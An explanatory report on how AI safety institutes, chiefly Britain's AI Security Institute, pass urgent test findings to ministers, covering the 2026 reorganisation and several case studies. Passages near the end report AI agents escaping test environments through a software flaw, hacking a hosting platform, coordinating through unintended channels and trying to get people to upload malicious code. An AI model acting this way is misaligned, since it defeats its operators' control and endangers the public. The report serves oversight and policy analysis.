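# Reporting lines from AI safety institutes to ministers and national security bodies

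## What AI safety institutes do, and how to read a reporting line

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test the most advanced AI models and advise the state on the risks. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American centre, inside the Commerce Department, has had three names in three years. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Canada also have institutes. The institutes try to find out, ideally before a model goes on sale, whether it can break into a computer network, help somebody make a biological weapon or escape its operators' control. Most have no power to act on their findings and can only report them to someone who does. A reporting line is the arrangement that determines whom an institute reports to, who gives it orders and who answers for it.

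*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the institutes to a British taskforce of April 2023, which the government turned into a permanent institute that November, the month of the AI summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced an institute at the same time, and Japan set one up in February 2024. The paper counts seven jurisdictions with an institute or similar body by autumn 2024.

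The UK government created its AI Safety Institute out of alarm at the speed of AI progress. In the foreword to the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary Michelle Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise". The government wanted its own testers because the companies that built the best models did most of the testing themselves, and nobody outside could check the results. Tests that touch on national security also need secret knowledge, which only governments hold. Ministers limited the institute's powers, so it would not be a regulator and would take no responsibility for any decision to release a model. But they expected its tests to act as an "early warning system" for some of the worst risks.

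Araujo and colleagues found the same restraint in the American and Japanese institutes. The European Union's AI Office, which regulates the market, was the clear exception among the seven. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has kept to this restraint. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, says the institute does not wish to impose requirements on developers. The institutes differ in how much testing they do themselves. Japan's announced early on that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on tests from elsewhere. Such an institute is more likely to pass on another country's urgent finding than to make one.

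### Access by permission

Testers need access to the model, and they usually get it because the company agrees. Leading companies had promised Britain's earlier taskforce "priority access" to their systems, and the government said in the institute's founding paper that it would seek the same for the institute. The American arrangement is more formal. In May 2026 NIST, the standards agency that houses the American centre, announced new agreements under which the centre tests companies' models before public release. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Araujo and colleagues suspect that being part of the state helps an institute negotiate access, since a company that refuses may prompt a law requiring it.

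Permission can also lapse suddenly. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which relayed a Politico story. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and The Straits Times carried the news the next day in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). By these accounts, a foreign government's request stood in the way of AISI's testing of new models for about two weeks.

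*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) pointed out that spring that British rules did not require anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a company declined to hand over a model before release. Even a well-designed reporting line cannot pass on test results for a model the testers never saw.

### What a capability finding looks like

A capability finding is a test result that shows what a model can do. For example, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that these two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network on every completed run, with no human help. The institute's engineers had built the network, called Zero Energy, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence authority. It had stronger security than an earlier simulation and no deliberately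 planted way in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times out of twelve, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts its quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

The score alone is not enough to decide whether a prime minister should hear of the result the same day. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same behaviour. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Still, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC thought the result serious enough to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now.

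An urgent finding is a capability finding that may call for a government decision within hours or days. Someone has to decide what separates urgent findings from ordinary ones, either in advance or when a result comes in, because test results alone don't determine this.

### Four lines and four masters

The term "reporting line" covers four separate relations, each of which can connect an institute to a different person or body. Officials and journalists tend to speak of "the" reporting line, as though an institute had one boss.

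The line of accountability is the one that organisation charts show. It covers who appoints the institute's leaders, who can dismiss them, who pays for the institute, and which minister answers for it in the legislature. This line can have two levels: a host body, which employs the staff, and a parent department, whose minister answers for the institute. When Araujo and colleagues wrote, the American institute sat inside NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department, and the Japanese one sat inside an information-technology agency under the economy ministry. Britain's institute had no agency between it and its parent department.

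The tasking line runs to whoever decides what the institute works on. In the United States, NIST said openly that the centre had renegotiated its older agreements with companies to reflect directives from the commerce secretary. Orders can also come from above the answerable minister. For example, AISI presented its October work on best practice as part of delivering a commitment the prime minister had made on 22 September.

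The information line concerns who receives findings, and in what order. The order matters because an official who hears second gets a version that the first recipient has already interpreted and perhaps softened.

The last element is clearance, the permission needed before a finding is passed on or published. A security service may control it because the result is classified, or a company may control it by contract. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which deals with outside evaluators in general, argues that the company side controls the terms of access and that the arrangements can limit what evaluators report. When the British MP Liam Byrne questioned the prime minister in committee on 30 November 2026, he complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in one evaluator's published work (Byrne 2026, *Today's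 AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A state institute has a stronger bargaining position than a small private evaluator, but it also works under agreements, and a reader should ask what is in them.

An invented example shows how each of the four can lead to someone different, and none to the prime minister. The science minister appoints the director of a sixty-person institute, funds its work and answers for it in parliament. A committee under the national security adviser, who worries about attacks on infrastructure, sets the programme of tests. The institute sends the results of cyber tests first to the national cyber agency, under an agreement between the two bodies. The company that lent the model has ten working days to check any written result for trade secrets before the institute may send it to anyone else.

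On a Friday evening, testers discover that an unreleased model can seize the controls of a standard water-treatment plant in under an hour. The company plans to release it on Tuesday. The engineer on duty tells the cyber agency, which starts to warn the water companies. The science minister hears nothing, because the company's ten days have only begun and nobody is sure whether a telephone call counts as a written result. The security adviser asked for the test, but the committee doesn't meet until the end of the month. Although nobody has broken a rule, the prime minister finds out from the news on Tuesday, unless one of the four calls sooner.

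### The five-part test

The invented country lacks a defined route, meaning a written path for an urgent finding. A route counts as defined here when five things are written down, and the same five questions apply to every country.

A usable trigger for an alert is an event that two officials would classify the same way, such as a model completing a named test unaided. "Serious concern" is a weaker trigger because a tired or cautious official can always decide that the concern is not yet serious. According to ICFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a think-tank overview, countries and companies agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit to develop shared thresholds, including a common view of when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks". An agreement to develop thresholds does not yet give officials a specific threshold at which they must report.

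A reporting line should name the post that sends the report, and someone should be on duty in that post at all hours. Naming only "the institute" is too vague, and the institute may hesitate to report an incident it caused. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament on 7 September that AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended in several incidents over the summer, and that one of these was AISI's own. By Narayan's account, AISI stopped the activity, investigated and published the results, as one would hope. Still, a reporting line is weaker if it depends on the institute to report its own accidents.

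The recipient must also be a specific post or office, so "policymakers" does not count. To count as reaching the head of government, the chain has to end in the prime minister's or president's office, or with someone who has a duty to brief that office.

It matters whether a reporting line sets a deadline, because a committee can later ask about a deadline that an official missed. Without one, an official who delivers a finding after three weeks has still complied with the rule.

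A fallback applies when a link in the reporting line is absent or refuses, such as when the director is on a flight, the minister prefers to wait, or the company withholds clearance. It names the next person to contact or lets the sender bypass whoever is blocking the report. It is probably the easiest of the five for a drafter to leave out, because writing it means admitting in advance that a colleague may fail.

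The test is easiest to see applied to a single sentence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a commitment in Anthropic's safety policy, which the company may have since revised, to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than the company's baseline standard. The sender is the company, and the trigger is fairly good, since the company has to decide which standard applies anyway. The recipient is vague, because any of a dozen agencies would fit the description, and there is no deadline or fallback. The British founding paper of 2023 does worse. It promised that the institute would "appropriately share its findings" with policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public, which gives a sender and many recipients but no trigger, deadline or fallback.

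### What the documents can settle

No single kind of document answers all five questions, and each kind invites a particular mistake.

| Document | What a reader can learn from it | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Whether the institute has a legal basis; any legal duty to report, with its sender, recipient and deadline | That officials carry out the duty, or that briefings stop where the duty stops |
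| Executive order or ministerial decision | Who sets tasks; sometimes a trigger, a recipient and a deadline | That agencies complied, or that the next government will keep it |
| Statement on changes to departments | Which minister now answers for the institute, and so a likely recipient | Who reads the findings first |
| Budget line | Who pays, and how much | Who sets the work or sees the results |
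| Appointment notice | Who announces and probably chooses the leaders, and so who fills the sender's post | Who can dismiss them, or whom they brief |
| Agreement with a security agency | Sender, recipient and timing between the two bodies | That anything travels onward to the head of government |
| Agreement with a company | Access, clearance, and what happens if the company refuses | What the state does with a finding once it has one |

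The absence of a founding statute can be informative about a reporting line. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that ministers set up AISI by decision, without legislation. There is therefore no AISI act containing a statutory duty to report. Another minister can change the arrangement by decision, and an official who ignored an internal reporting rule would answer to a manager rather than a court.

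Governments often announce an agreement without publishing its text. Readers of a press release about a partnership between an institute and a cyber agency can learn that the two bodies talk, but seldom whether the agency must pass a warning upward or how soon.

Official websites are the most convenient source but the least reliable on structure. At the end of November 2026, the footer of AISI's site still placed the institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, had issued both Narayan's September statement and the notice of a new vice-chair, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A reader who relied on the footer might well look for the answerable minister in the wrong department. When two official pages disagree, the later and more formal one should normally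 take precedence, and a statement to a legislature is stronger evidence than a website footer.

### Duty, habit and publication

Evidence that a head of government received a finding does not prove that a reporting line exists, because a test result can reach a prime minister in three ways.

A duty to report upward is a written obligation on a named sender. It still applies when the people change or the news is unwelcome, and someone can be held accountable for a breach. A habit of briefing may work just as well for years, but it depends on particular people, such as a director whose calls a minister returns or an adviser who once worked at the institute, and it can end with a reshuffle. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote directly to the head of government, who had the letter within a day and quoted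 it to a parliamentary committee. The directors therefore had access, but this doesn't establish whether any rule required them to write, or would have required it if they had preferred to keep quiet.

Publication is a separate channel, since a blog post is available to the prime minister and everyone else, including people who want to copy the attack. It comes out after clearance, so it may lack details needed for a decision. Its date also shows little about the information line. When AISI published the Zero Energy result, ministers might have known for weeks or might have read it that morning. An institute that publishes often is easier for outsiders to check, which is valuable, but this has little to do with how quickly it informs ministers.

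### How to word a verdict

For most countries, a search finds no published, defined reporting route. This does not prove that no route exists, because governments have good reasons to keep one private. Publishing the trigger for a report would show what testers look for, both to hostile states and to companies that wanted to stay just below it. Governments everywhere keep duty rosters and contact lists internal. Where an institute works with intelligence agencies, the whole procedure may be classified.

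The silence is still some evidence, but its weight depends on the document. It means nothing in a budget table and more in Narayan's statement, which followed a summer of incidents. Narayan set out in detail what the government was doing about them, including spending £115 million on two programmes, one of which is to build a capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan also said that AISI's purpose was to ground government action in independent evidence, but described no path by which an urgent finding would reach the prime minister. Because the statement was an obvious place for a minister to mention such a path, the omission should make a reader slightly more doubtful that one exists, though the text would have been the same if the procedure were classified. A secret route also has a practical weakness, because even if it is set out in cabinet papers, it will not work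 on a Friday night if the engineer on duty has never heard of it.

A verdict should claim only what the evidence supports. If public documents set out all five parts, the country has a published, defined route. If they set out only some, the route is partial, and the verdict should name what is missing, since a missing deadline is a very different fault from a missing recipient. If they set out none, the verdict should say that no published route had been found as of a given date and that an internal or classified one may exist. Saying that a country has no route requires positive evidence, such as an admission by a responsible minister or a finding by an auditor with access to the files. A letter that reaches a prime minister overnight is good evidence of access, but it doesn't change any of these verdicts.

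## To whom Britain's AI Security Institute answers

The AI Security Institute has been part of the Cabinet Office since July 2026. It grew out of a taskforce whose chair reported directly to the prime minister, and for most of its history it was part of a technology ministry that no longer exists. Each move changed who was likely to hear of a finding first, but the official announcements of the moves contain no rule about who should.

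### From taskforce to directorate

On 18 June 2023, Rishi Sunak's government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth would be "reporting directly to the Prime Minister and Technology Secretary". On paper, Hogarth could therefore take bad news to the Prime Minister without first persuading a department. The taskforce had an initial £100 million and was modelled on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce, which could make decisions quickly under delegated authority. The technology secretary's ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), already helped run the taskforce, and it shared with Hogarth the responsibility for identifying conflicts between the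 chair's investments and public duties.

That November, the taskforce became a permanent institute within DSIT, as a directorate, which is an ordinary division of a ministry. Hogarth stayed on as chair, but the government did not mention a direct line to the prime minister when it announced the institute's new name in 2025. The line may have survived in practice. The AI Security Institute claims on its website to have a "unique structure within the government" that lets it work like a startup, but this appears to refer to recruitment and pace, and it does not establish who receives the results.

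The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work would not change. However, its emphasis shifted to chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it would leave bias and freedom of speech to others.

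Ten days later Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, wherever they came from, and had set up a team on criminal misuse within it (Kyle, 2025). The letter makes it unusually clear that the secretary of state decided what AISI worked on at that time.

AISI gained a personal link to Downing Street in August, when its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser. According to 10 Downing Street's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), Leung would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Leung held both posts until the end of September 2026. Few written procedures would get news to ministers faster, but the arrangement depended on one person.

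### The reorganisation of July 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT almost at once, in a reorganization announced on 21 July (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). According to the UK government's fact sheet from the next day, *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI went to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), while telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department.

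The UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* page now records that DSIT "existed until 2026", but AISI's website still named DSIT at the end of November.

Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC). It houses the prime minister's own staff at No 10, a new unit for regional growth called No 10 North, and the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister and Cabinet. It also contains a new AI Taskforce. This shares its name with the taskforce of 2023 and is also modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, but the two are otherwise unconnected.

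Official accounts differ on where this left AISI. According to the fact sheet, responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office. *AI to power change at the heart of government*, which the UK government published two days later, says it moved to the OPMC. Both can be true, since the OPMC contains part of the Cabinet Office. But an institute inside the OPMC would sit with the prime minister's closest officials, while one elsewhere in the Cabinet Office might be several managers away from them.

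AISI appears to sit beside the AI Taskforce, under the same minister, and neither announcement puts it under the Taskforce. The Taskforce exists to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy, with growth and better public services as its remit. Narayan, the AI minister, leads the Taskforce, which reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, the most senior civil servant. Its chair, the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. Leung became both AISI's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser on leaving the earlier posts, but the Cabinet Office described the new work as strategic advice, which falls short of directing either body.

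In 2023, the chair of the body that tested AI models had a written direct line to the prime minister. In the 2026 announcements, the person with that line is Vallance, who chairs a body set up mainly to spread the use of AI. He could pass on a warning from AISI, but nothing in the published remit requires him to.

The reorganisation also gave Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. In July Narayan had spoken first of reindustrialising with AI and then of securing the country. By October Narayan was putting safety first, telling an audience at Imperial College that the prime minister had granted the seat because the government's first responsibility was to keep the country safe (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

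Narayan attends Cabinet but ranks as a minister of state, and used that title to sign a letter to a Commons committee in September (Narayan, 2026). Kyle had been a secretary of state and a full member of Cabinet. AISI therefore moved closer to the prime minister, but the minister who handles it day to day is now more junior.

### The present chain, link by link

Louise Haigh ranks above Narayan in the Cabinet Office. Civil Service World's *Louise Haigh given key centre-of-government role as Andy Burnham names cabinet* lists Haigh as minister for the Cabinet Office, First Secretary of State and Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster. With Haigh included, the reporting chain has five links.

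| Link | Who holds it | What the public documents leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Directors of AISI | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | Which of them would send an urgent finding, and who stands in at night |
| Senior official | Not named; possibly Antonia Romeo or someone below | Who manages the directors and whether that person clears findings |
| AI minister | Kanishka Narayan, in the Cabinet Office and BIST | Whether Narayan must pass a finding on, and how soon |
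| Head of the department | Louise Haigh | How Haigh and Narayan divide responsibility for AISI |
| Prime minister | Andy Burnham | Whether anyone has a duty to brief No 10 |

The most important unknown is which senior official AISI answers to. Directors of a unit inside a British department normally answer to a more senior civil servant, who sees their advice before ministers do or at the same time. The government named Romeo as a superior of the AI Taskforce but not of AISI. Romeo is a reasonable guess because the Cabinet Secretary is the most senior official at the centre of government, but a director general whom no press release has mentioned is just as plausible.

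Several people outside the reporting chain could help bypass parts of it. Leung can speak to both AISI and the Taskforce, and Vallance can speak to Burnham. A prime minister's adviser on AI could provide another direct route, but when the Cabinet Office announced Leung's departure in September, it said only that a successor would follow in due course.

The prime minister now also sets some of AISI's work. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham promised on 30 November that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries. Burnham also asked the institute to publish its letter of the previous day. Because the prime minister has been involved in assigning work and in at least one decision about publication, the prime minister's staff are more likely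 to know AISI's directors well enough to take a call from them.

### Money, law and Parliament

AISI's budget is hard to isolate. As a directorate it was funded through DSIT, and the Cabinet Office has presumably taken over the budget along with the institute, though the July announcements do not mention money. The autumn 2026 Budget added £500 million to the £200 million from the last spending review. The Prime Minister's Office said the £500 million covers frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It is unclear how much of either sum goes to AISI. An institute without a separately published budget depends on its parent department's goodwill, and a minister could shrink it without a vote in Parliament.

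Ministers set up AISI without a statutory basis, and it still has none. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned to give it statutory powers. Clark (2025) replied for DSIT in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

The position had not changed by 18 November 2026, when the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised AISI's work but listed ten gaps around it, including the lack of powers to demand access to models or halt a release, and the lack of compulsory incident reporting. It pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to a model nor action when the state and a company disagree about its safety. These gaps mostly concern companies' obligations to the state. The committee said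 much less about AISI's obligations to ministers, which suggests that MPs regard getting information from companies as the harder problem.

Parliament's oversight of AISI is weak. In July, the same committee asked to meet the institute, but the request went unconfirmed for almost two months, and AISI then offered a date when members would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way, and sent a copy to Narayan. AISI appeared before the committee on 13 October, on a panel with senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

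The reorganisation has made it unclear which committee should summon AISI. Byrne's committee examines BIST, which does not include AISI, and Onwurah's science committee was set up to examine DSIT, which no longer exists. Onwurah nevertheless wrote to Narayan on 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026) to ask what reporting requirements applied after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Both committees can reach Narayan because half of the minister's job is in BIST. This works for now, but a prime minister could end it by giving the AI minister a single department.

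### Sideways links to the security bodies

AISI works with at least four security bodies, and the government has described most of these links as partnerships. Kyle's letter of February 2025 gives the fullest account. AISI's criminal misuse team does research directly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. AISI works closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, on scientific capabilities of advanced AI that could have both civilian and military uses. It also works with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a government-backed research programme, and builds on the NCSC's expertise.

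These arrangements probably mean that specialists elsewhere in government hear of some findings early. A Home Office researcher on a joint project would know its results before any minister did. But Kyle did not say who tells whom or how quickly, and later ministers have not said either. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer of 5 March, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the institute works with "the national security community and government experts" but did not describe a procedure for sharing findings.

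The NCSC link could matter most in an emergency, because a cyber finding that AISI shared with the centre could reach ministers without passing through Narayan. The centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, for which the foreign secretary has traditionally answered. Information from the NCSC does reach the prime minister. In the transcript that Byrne published, Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Those reports came from victims of attacks, though, and it is not public whether the results of AISI's model tests also reach the prime minister through the NCSC.

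The National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers chaired by the prime minister, sits at the top of the security system. The UK government's May 2026 *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* names eight members of the Council, and the technology secretary is not one of them. The technology secretary did sit on the Council's separate resilience committee, which was chaired by the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, who was also a member of the Council. In a list the government issued after the July changes, the First Secretary of State chairs the resilience committee.

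Haigh now holds both titles, so the head of AISI's department chairs the group of ministers who prepare for national emergencies. Under the old arrangement, AISI's secretary of state was one of the group's ten members. This is perhaps the move's most useful effect on how an urgent finding is handled, although it still depends on Haigh hearing of the finding. The July announcements do not mention it.

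Outsiders are unlikely to learn whether the Council ever discusses AISI's results. Jarvis (2025), in *National Security Council*, told Parliament that ministers do not normally disclose what Cabinet committees discuss or how often they meet. The lack of a public record is therefore weak evidence that the Council does not discuss the results.

### The new Cabinet committee on AI

On 30 November 2026 Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the prime minister. Its purpose is to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. The announcement does not include a list of members or terms of reference.

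AISI almost certainly has no seat. The Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees* describes these committees as groups of ministers whose collective decisions bind the whole government, and AISI's directors are officials. They might attend to present evidence, but only if the chair invited them. Ministers ordinarily submit a committee's papers, so Narayan, Haigh or another minister would need to put forward any paper based on AISI's findings. Nothing published gives the institute a right to place a paper on the agenda itself.

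The May list says that officials and outside representatives may attend the government's emergency committee, known as COBR, depending on the emergency. Its entries for the other committees mention only further ministers. AISI's experts could therefore attend COBR during a crisis. But COBR considers the response to an emergency, so somebody must first decide that a test result amounts to one.

In May, Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, also chaired a Digital and Technology committee, on which the technology secretary sat. The new committee has a narrower subject, so ministers will not have to divide its time between AI and the digitisation of public services. If it meets often, ministers could hear about AISI's findings regularly. It could also disappear quickly, because prime ministers can create and abolish such committees at will, as the Institute for Government notes. The Cabinet Office's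 public list of committees, last updated on 23 September, does not yet show the new committee's members.

### What the move gained and lost

Dunlop called the reorganisation a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, published by the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works. Dunlop argued that DSIT had taken three years to become established and could consider AI together with other technologies and the government's digital strategy. Three departments now share that work, and the AI minister has responsibilities in two of them, neither of which hosts the Government Digital Service. Dunlop added that placing a subject at the centre of government does not guarantee results, since the digital service had struggled to transform government from inside the Cabinet Office.

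Most of this concerns the spread of AI through public services, where the hard part is coordination across departments. An urgent finding instead needs one person to reach another quickly, and being close to the prime minister helps. Dunlop's call for clearer responsibilities is harder to argue against. A duty officer at AISI who checked the official announcements would find two accounts of where the institute now sits, and a minister who works for two departments.

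Cybersecurity policy went to the culture department while AISI went to the Cabinet Office. In SC Magazine UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*, Grace Carter of the software company Elastic asked whether the two could stay coordinated, and named AISI and the NCSC as bodies that depend on close collaboration. Yogesh Agarwal of the firm RightCue said that AI systems create new openings for attack and need cyber controls to protect them, so separate departments may produce rules that fit together badly.

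This objection applies less to the warning itself than to what happens afterwards. Even before July, AISI and the NCSC had always cooperated across a departmental boundary. When ministers wrote to businesses about AI-enabled attacks in April 2026, Kendall signed for DSIT and Jarvis for the Cabinet Office (*AI cyber threats*, 2026). The trouble would start if a serious finding called for a new rule for water companies or data centres, because the people who know what the model can do would work in one department and those who write cyber policy in another.

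Carter also argued in favour of placing AISI in the Cabinet Office, because this gives it more direct influence over decisions that cross departments. Many urgent findings would require such decisions. A model that can break into hospital networks, for example, concerns the health department, the NCSC and the foreign ministry at once, and the Cabinet Office exists to coordinate departments.

One drawback of the centre, which these critics did not raise, is that Narayan both leads the drive to spread AI through the economy and answers for the institute that may have to report that a model is too dangerous to release. DSIT's ministers faced the same conflict, but the July changes brought the two jobs closer together. A minister who has just announced a new AI service for hospitals could be slow to pass on bad news about the model behind it. On balance, the move seems to have improved AISI's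 access to the prime minister but made it somewhat less clear who must do what.

### The written arrangements under the five-part test

The government has listed the dangers that AISI should study, such as help with biological weapons and cyber-attacks, but no published text specifies a test result that anyone must report. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer of 28 April 2026, describes the institute's role as building an evidence base to inform government decisions, which an official could do with a weekly summary.

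No public text names a sender either, or requires the two directors or anyone in a post below them to send an urgent finding at any hour. The directors are the obvious candidates, and a sensible duty officer would ring one of them.

Of the parts of a reporting line, the reorganisation came closest to supplying a recipient. Narayan answers for AISI and sits at the cabinet table, and Haigh runs the department. But answering for an institute does not make a minister the required recipient of its urgent findings, and neither minister has a published duty to brief the prime minister on them. Of the people named in the July announcements, only Vallance has an explicit direct line to Burnham, as chair of the AI Taskforce.

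No published rule sets a deadline for AISI's reports to ministers. By contrast, the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the Prime Minister's Office described it in November, would require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

If Narayan were unreachable, the directors could try Haigh, Romeo, Vallance or the NCSC, and one of these calls would probably succeed because senior British officials mostly know one another. But no published document specifies whom to try first or allows the directors to bypass a minister who would rather wait. As of early December 2026, Britain has no published route for urgent findings, though an internal or classified one may exist.

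## How AISI's findings reached the British prime minister in 2026

No reporting route has been published, so the best evidence of how AISI's findings reach ministers comes from individual cases. Three from 2026 left a public record: the spring's cyber tests, especially those of Anthropic's model Mythos; the summer's incidents in which AI agents exceeded their operators' intentions, one of them at AISI itself; and a letter that the institute's directors sent to Andy Burnham on 29 November. The record shows when Burnham received the letter, but for the earlier findings it begins only with ministers' public statements.

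| Finding | Date | Sender | First known recipient | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos has much stronger cyber abilities | Before 16 April | AISI | Probably Liz Kendall and Dan Jarvis, by 15 April | Unknown | Open letter to businesses |
| The length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months | May | AISI, by publishing it | Unknown | Unknown; Narayan cited it on 7 September | Evidence in Narayan's statement to Parliament |
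| An AI agent went beyond what AISI intended | Summer | AISI | Unknown; Narayan knew by 7 September | Unknown | Published investigation, tighter test security |
| AI could advance faster than people can control it | 29 November | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | Andy Burnham | Same day | Warning to MPs, four principles for the G20 |

### Mythos and the spring cyber tests

In the Lords debate *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* on 16 June, the government's spokesperson said that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with early access to the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable, and that this access had helped to identify risks in advance. According to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network.

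On 15 April, Kendall, then technology secretary, and Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, responded publicly in a letter to business leaders. They wrote that new AI models were becoming able to find weaknesses, which used to require rare expertise. The government's notice the next day, published by Wired-Gov as *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), cited AISI's analysis of Mythos and mentioned a letter to the Financial Times from Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, urging organisations to raise their security standards. Because two ministers and the head of the cyber agency seldom publish matching letters in the same week without preparation, AISI's conclusions had probably reached all three before 15 April.

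It is less certain how ministers first heard about the model. According to Wired-Gov, the letter followed an announcement that some new models could find weak cyber defences at unprecedented speed, so ministers may have been reacting to public news, with AISI's analysis as confirmation. AISI may instead have warned them earlier. The Lords spokesperson's remark about identifying risks in advance is consistent with an earlier warning, but the spokesperson was describing what the testers did with the models and did not say whom they told.

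No public document appears to record when Keir Starmer, then prime minister, learned of the result. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, writes that the chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event after Mythos had found thousands of unknown software flaws. If so, the news had reached the chancellor within a few months at most. But Ritchie is a commentator arguing for regulation, gives no exact date and does not credit AISI with the warning.

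AISI may well tell the company that made a model about a result before it tells anyone else outside the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, and part of its job is to help developers strengthen their models at that stage. Telling the company first is sensible because the company can repair weaknesses in the model's safeguards. It would still matter whether a minister hears at the same time or only after the repair.

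In May 2026, AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above that trend. Researchers usually measure a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. Doubling every five months means growing about fivefold in a year and about twelvefold over the roughly eighteen months from late 2024 to May 2026. If the best models could complete one-hour tasks at the start, those at the end could complete tasks that take a person a day and a half of office work.

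A trend like this matters for planning, but it does not become urgent on any particular day. A rule requiring officials to call a minister would have been much easier to write for the Mythos result, since a model either completes all 32 steps or does not. For the trend, someone would have to choose in advance the task length that triggers the call. Narayan cited the doubling to Parliament on 7 September, about four months after AISI published it. Ministers may have learned of it earlier, because anyone in government could have read the finding in May.

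### The summer incidents

Narayan's September statement dealt mainly with incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Narayan told Parliament that in each case the operators had given an AI agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no further instruction. One agent exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels nobody had intended them to use. Some agents tried to get real people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code to the internet. Narayan did not say which organisation most of these events involved, but did disclose that AISI had deliberately given its agent internet access.

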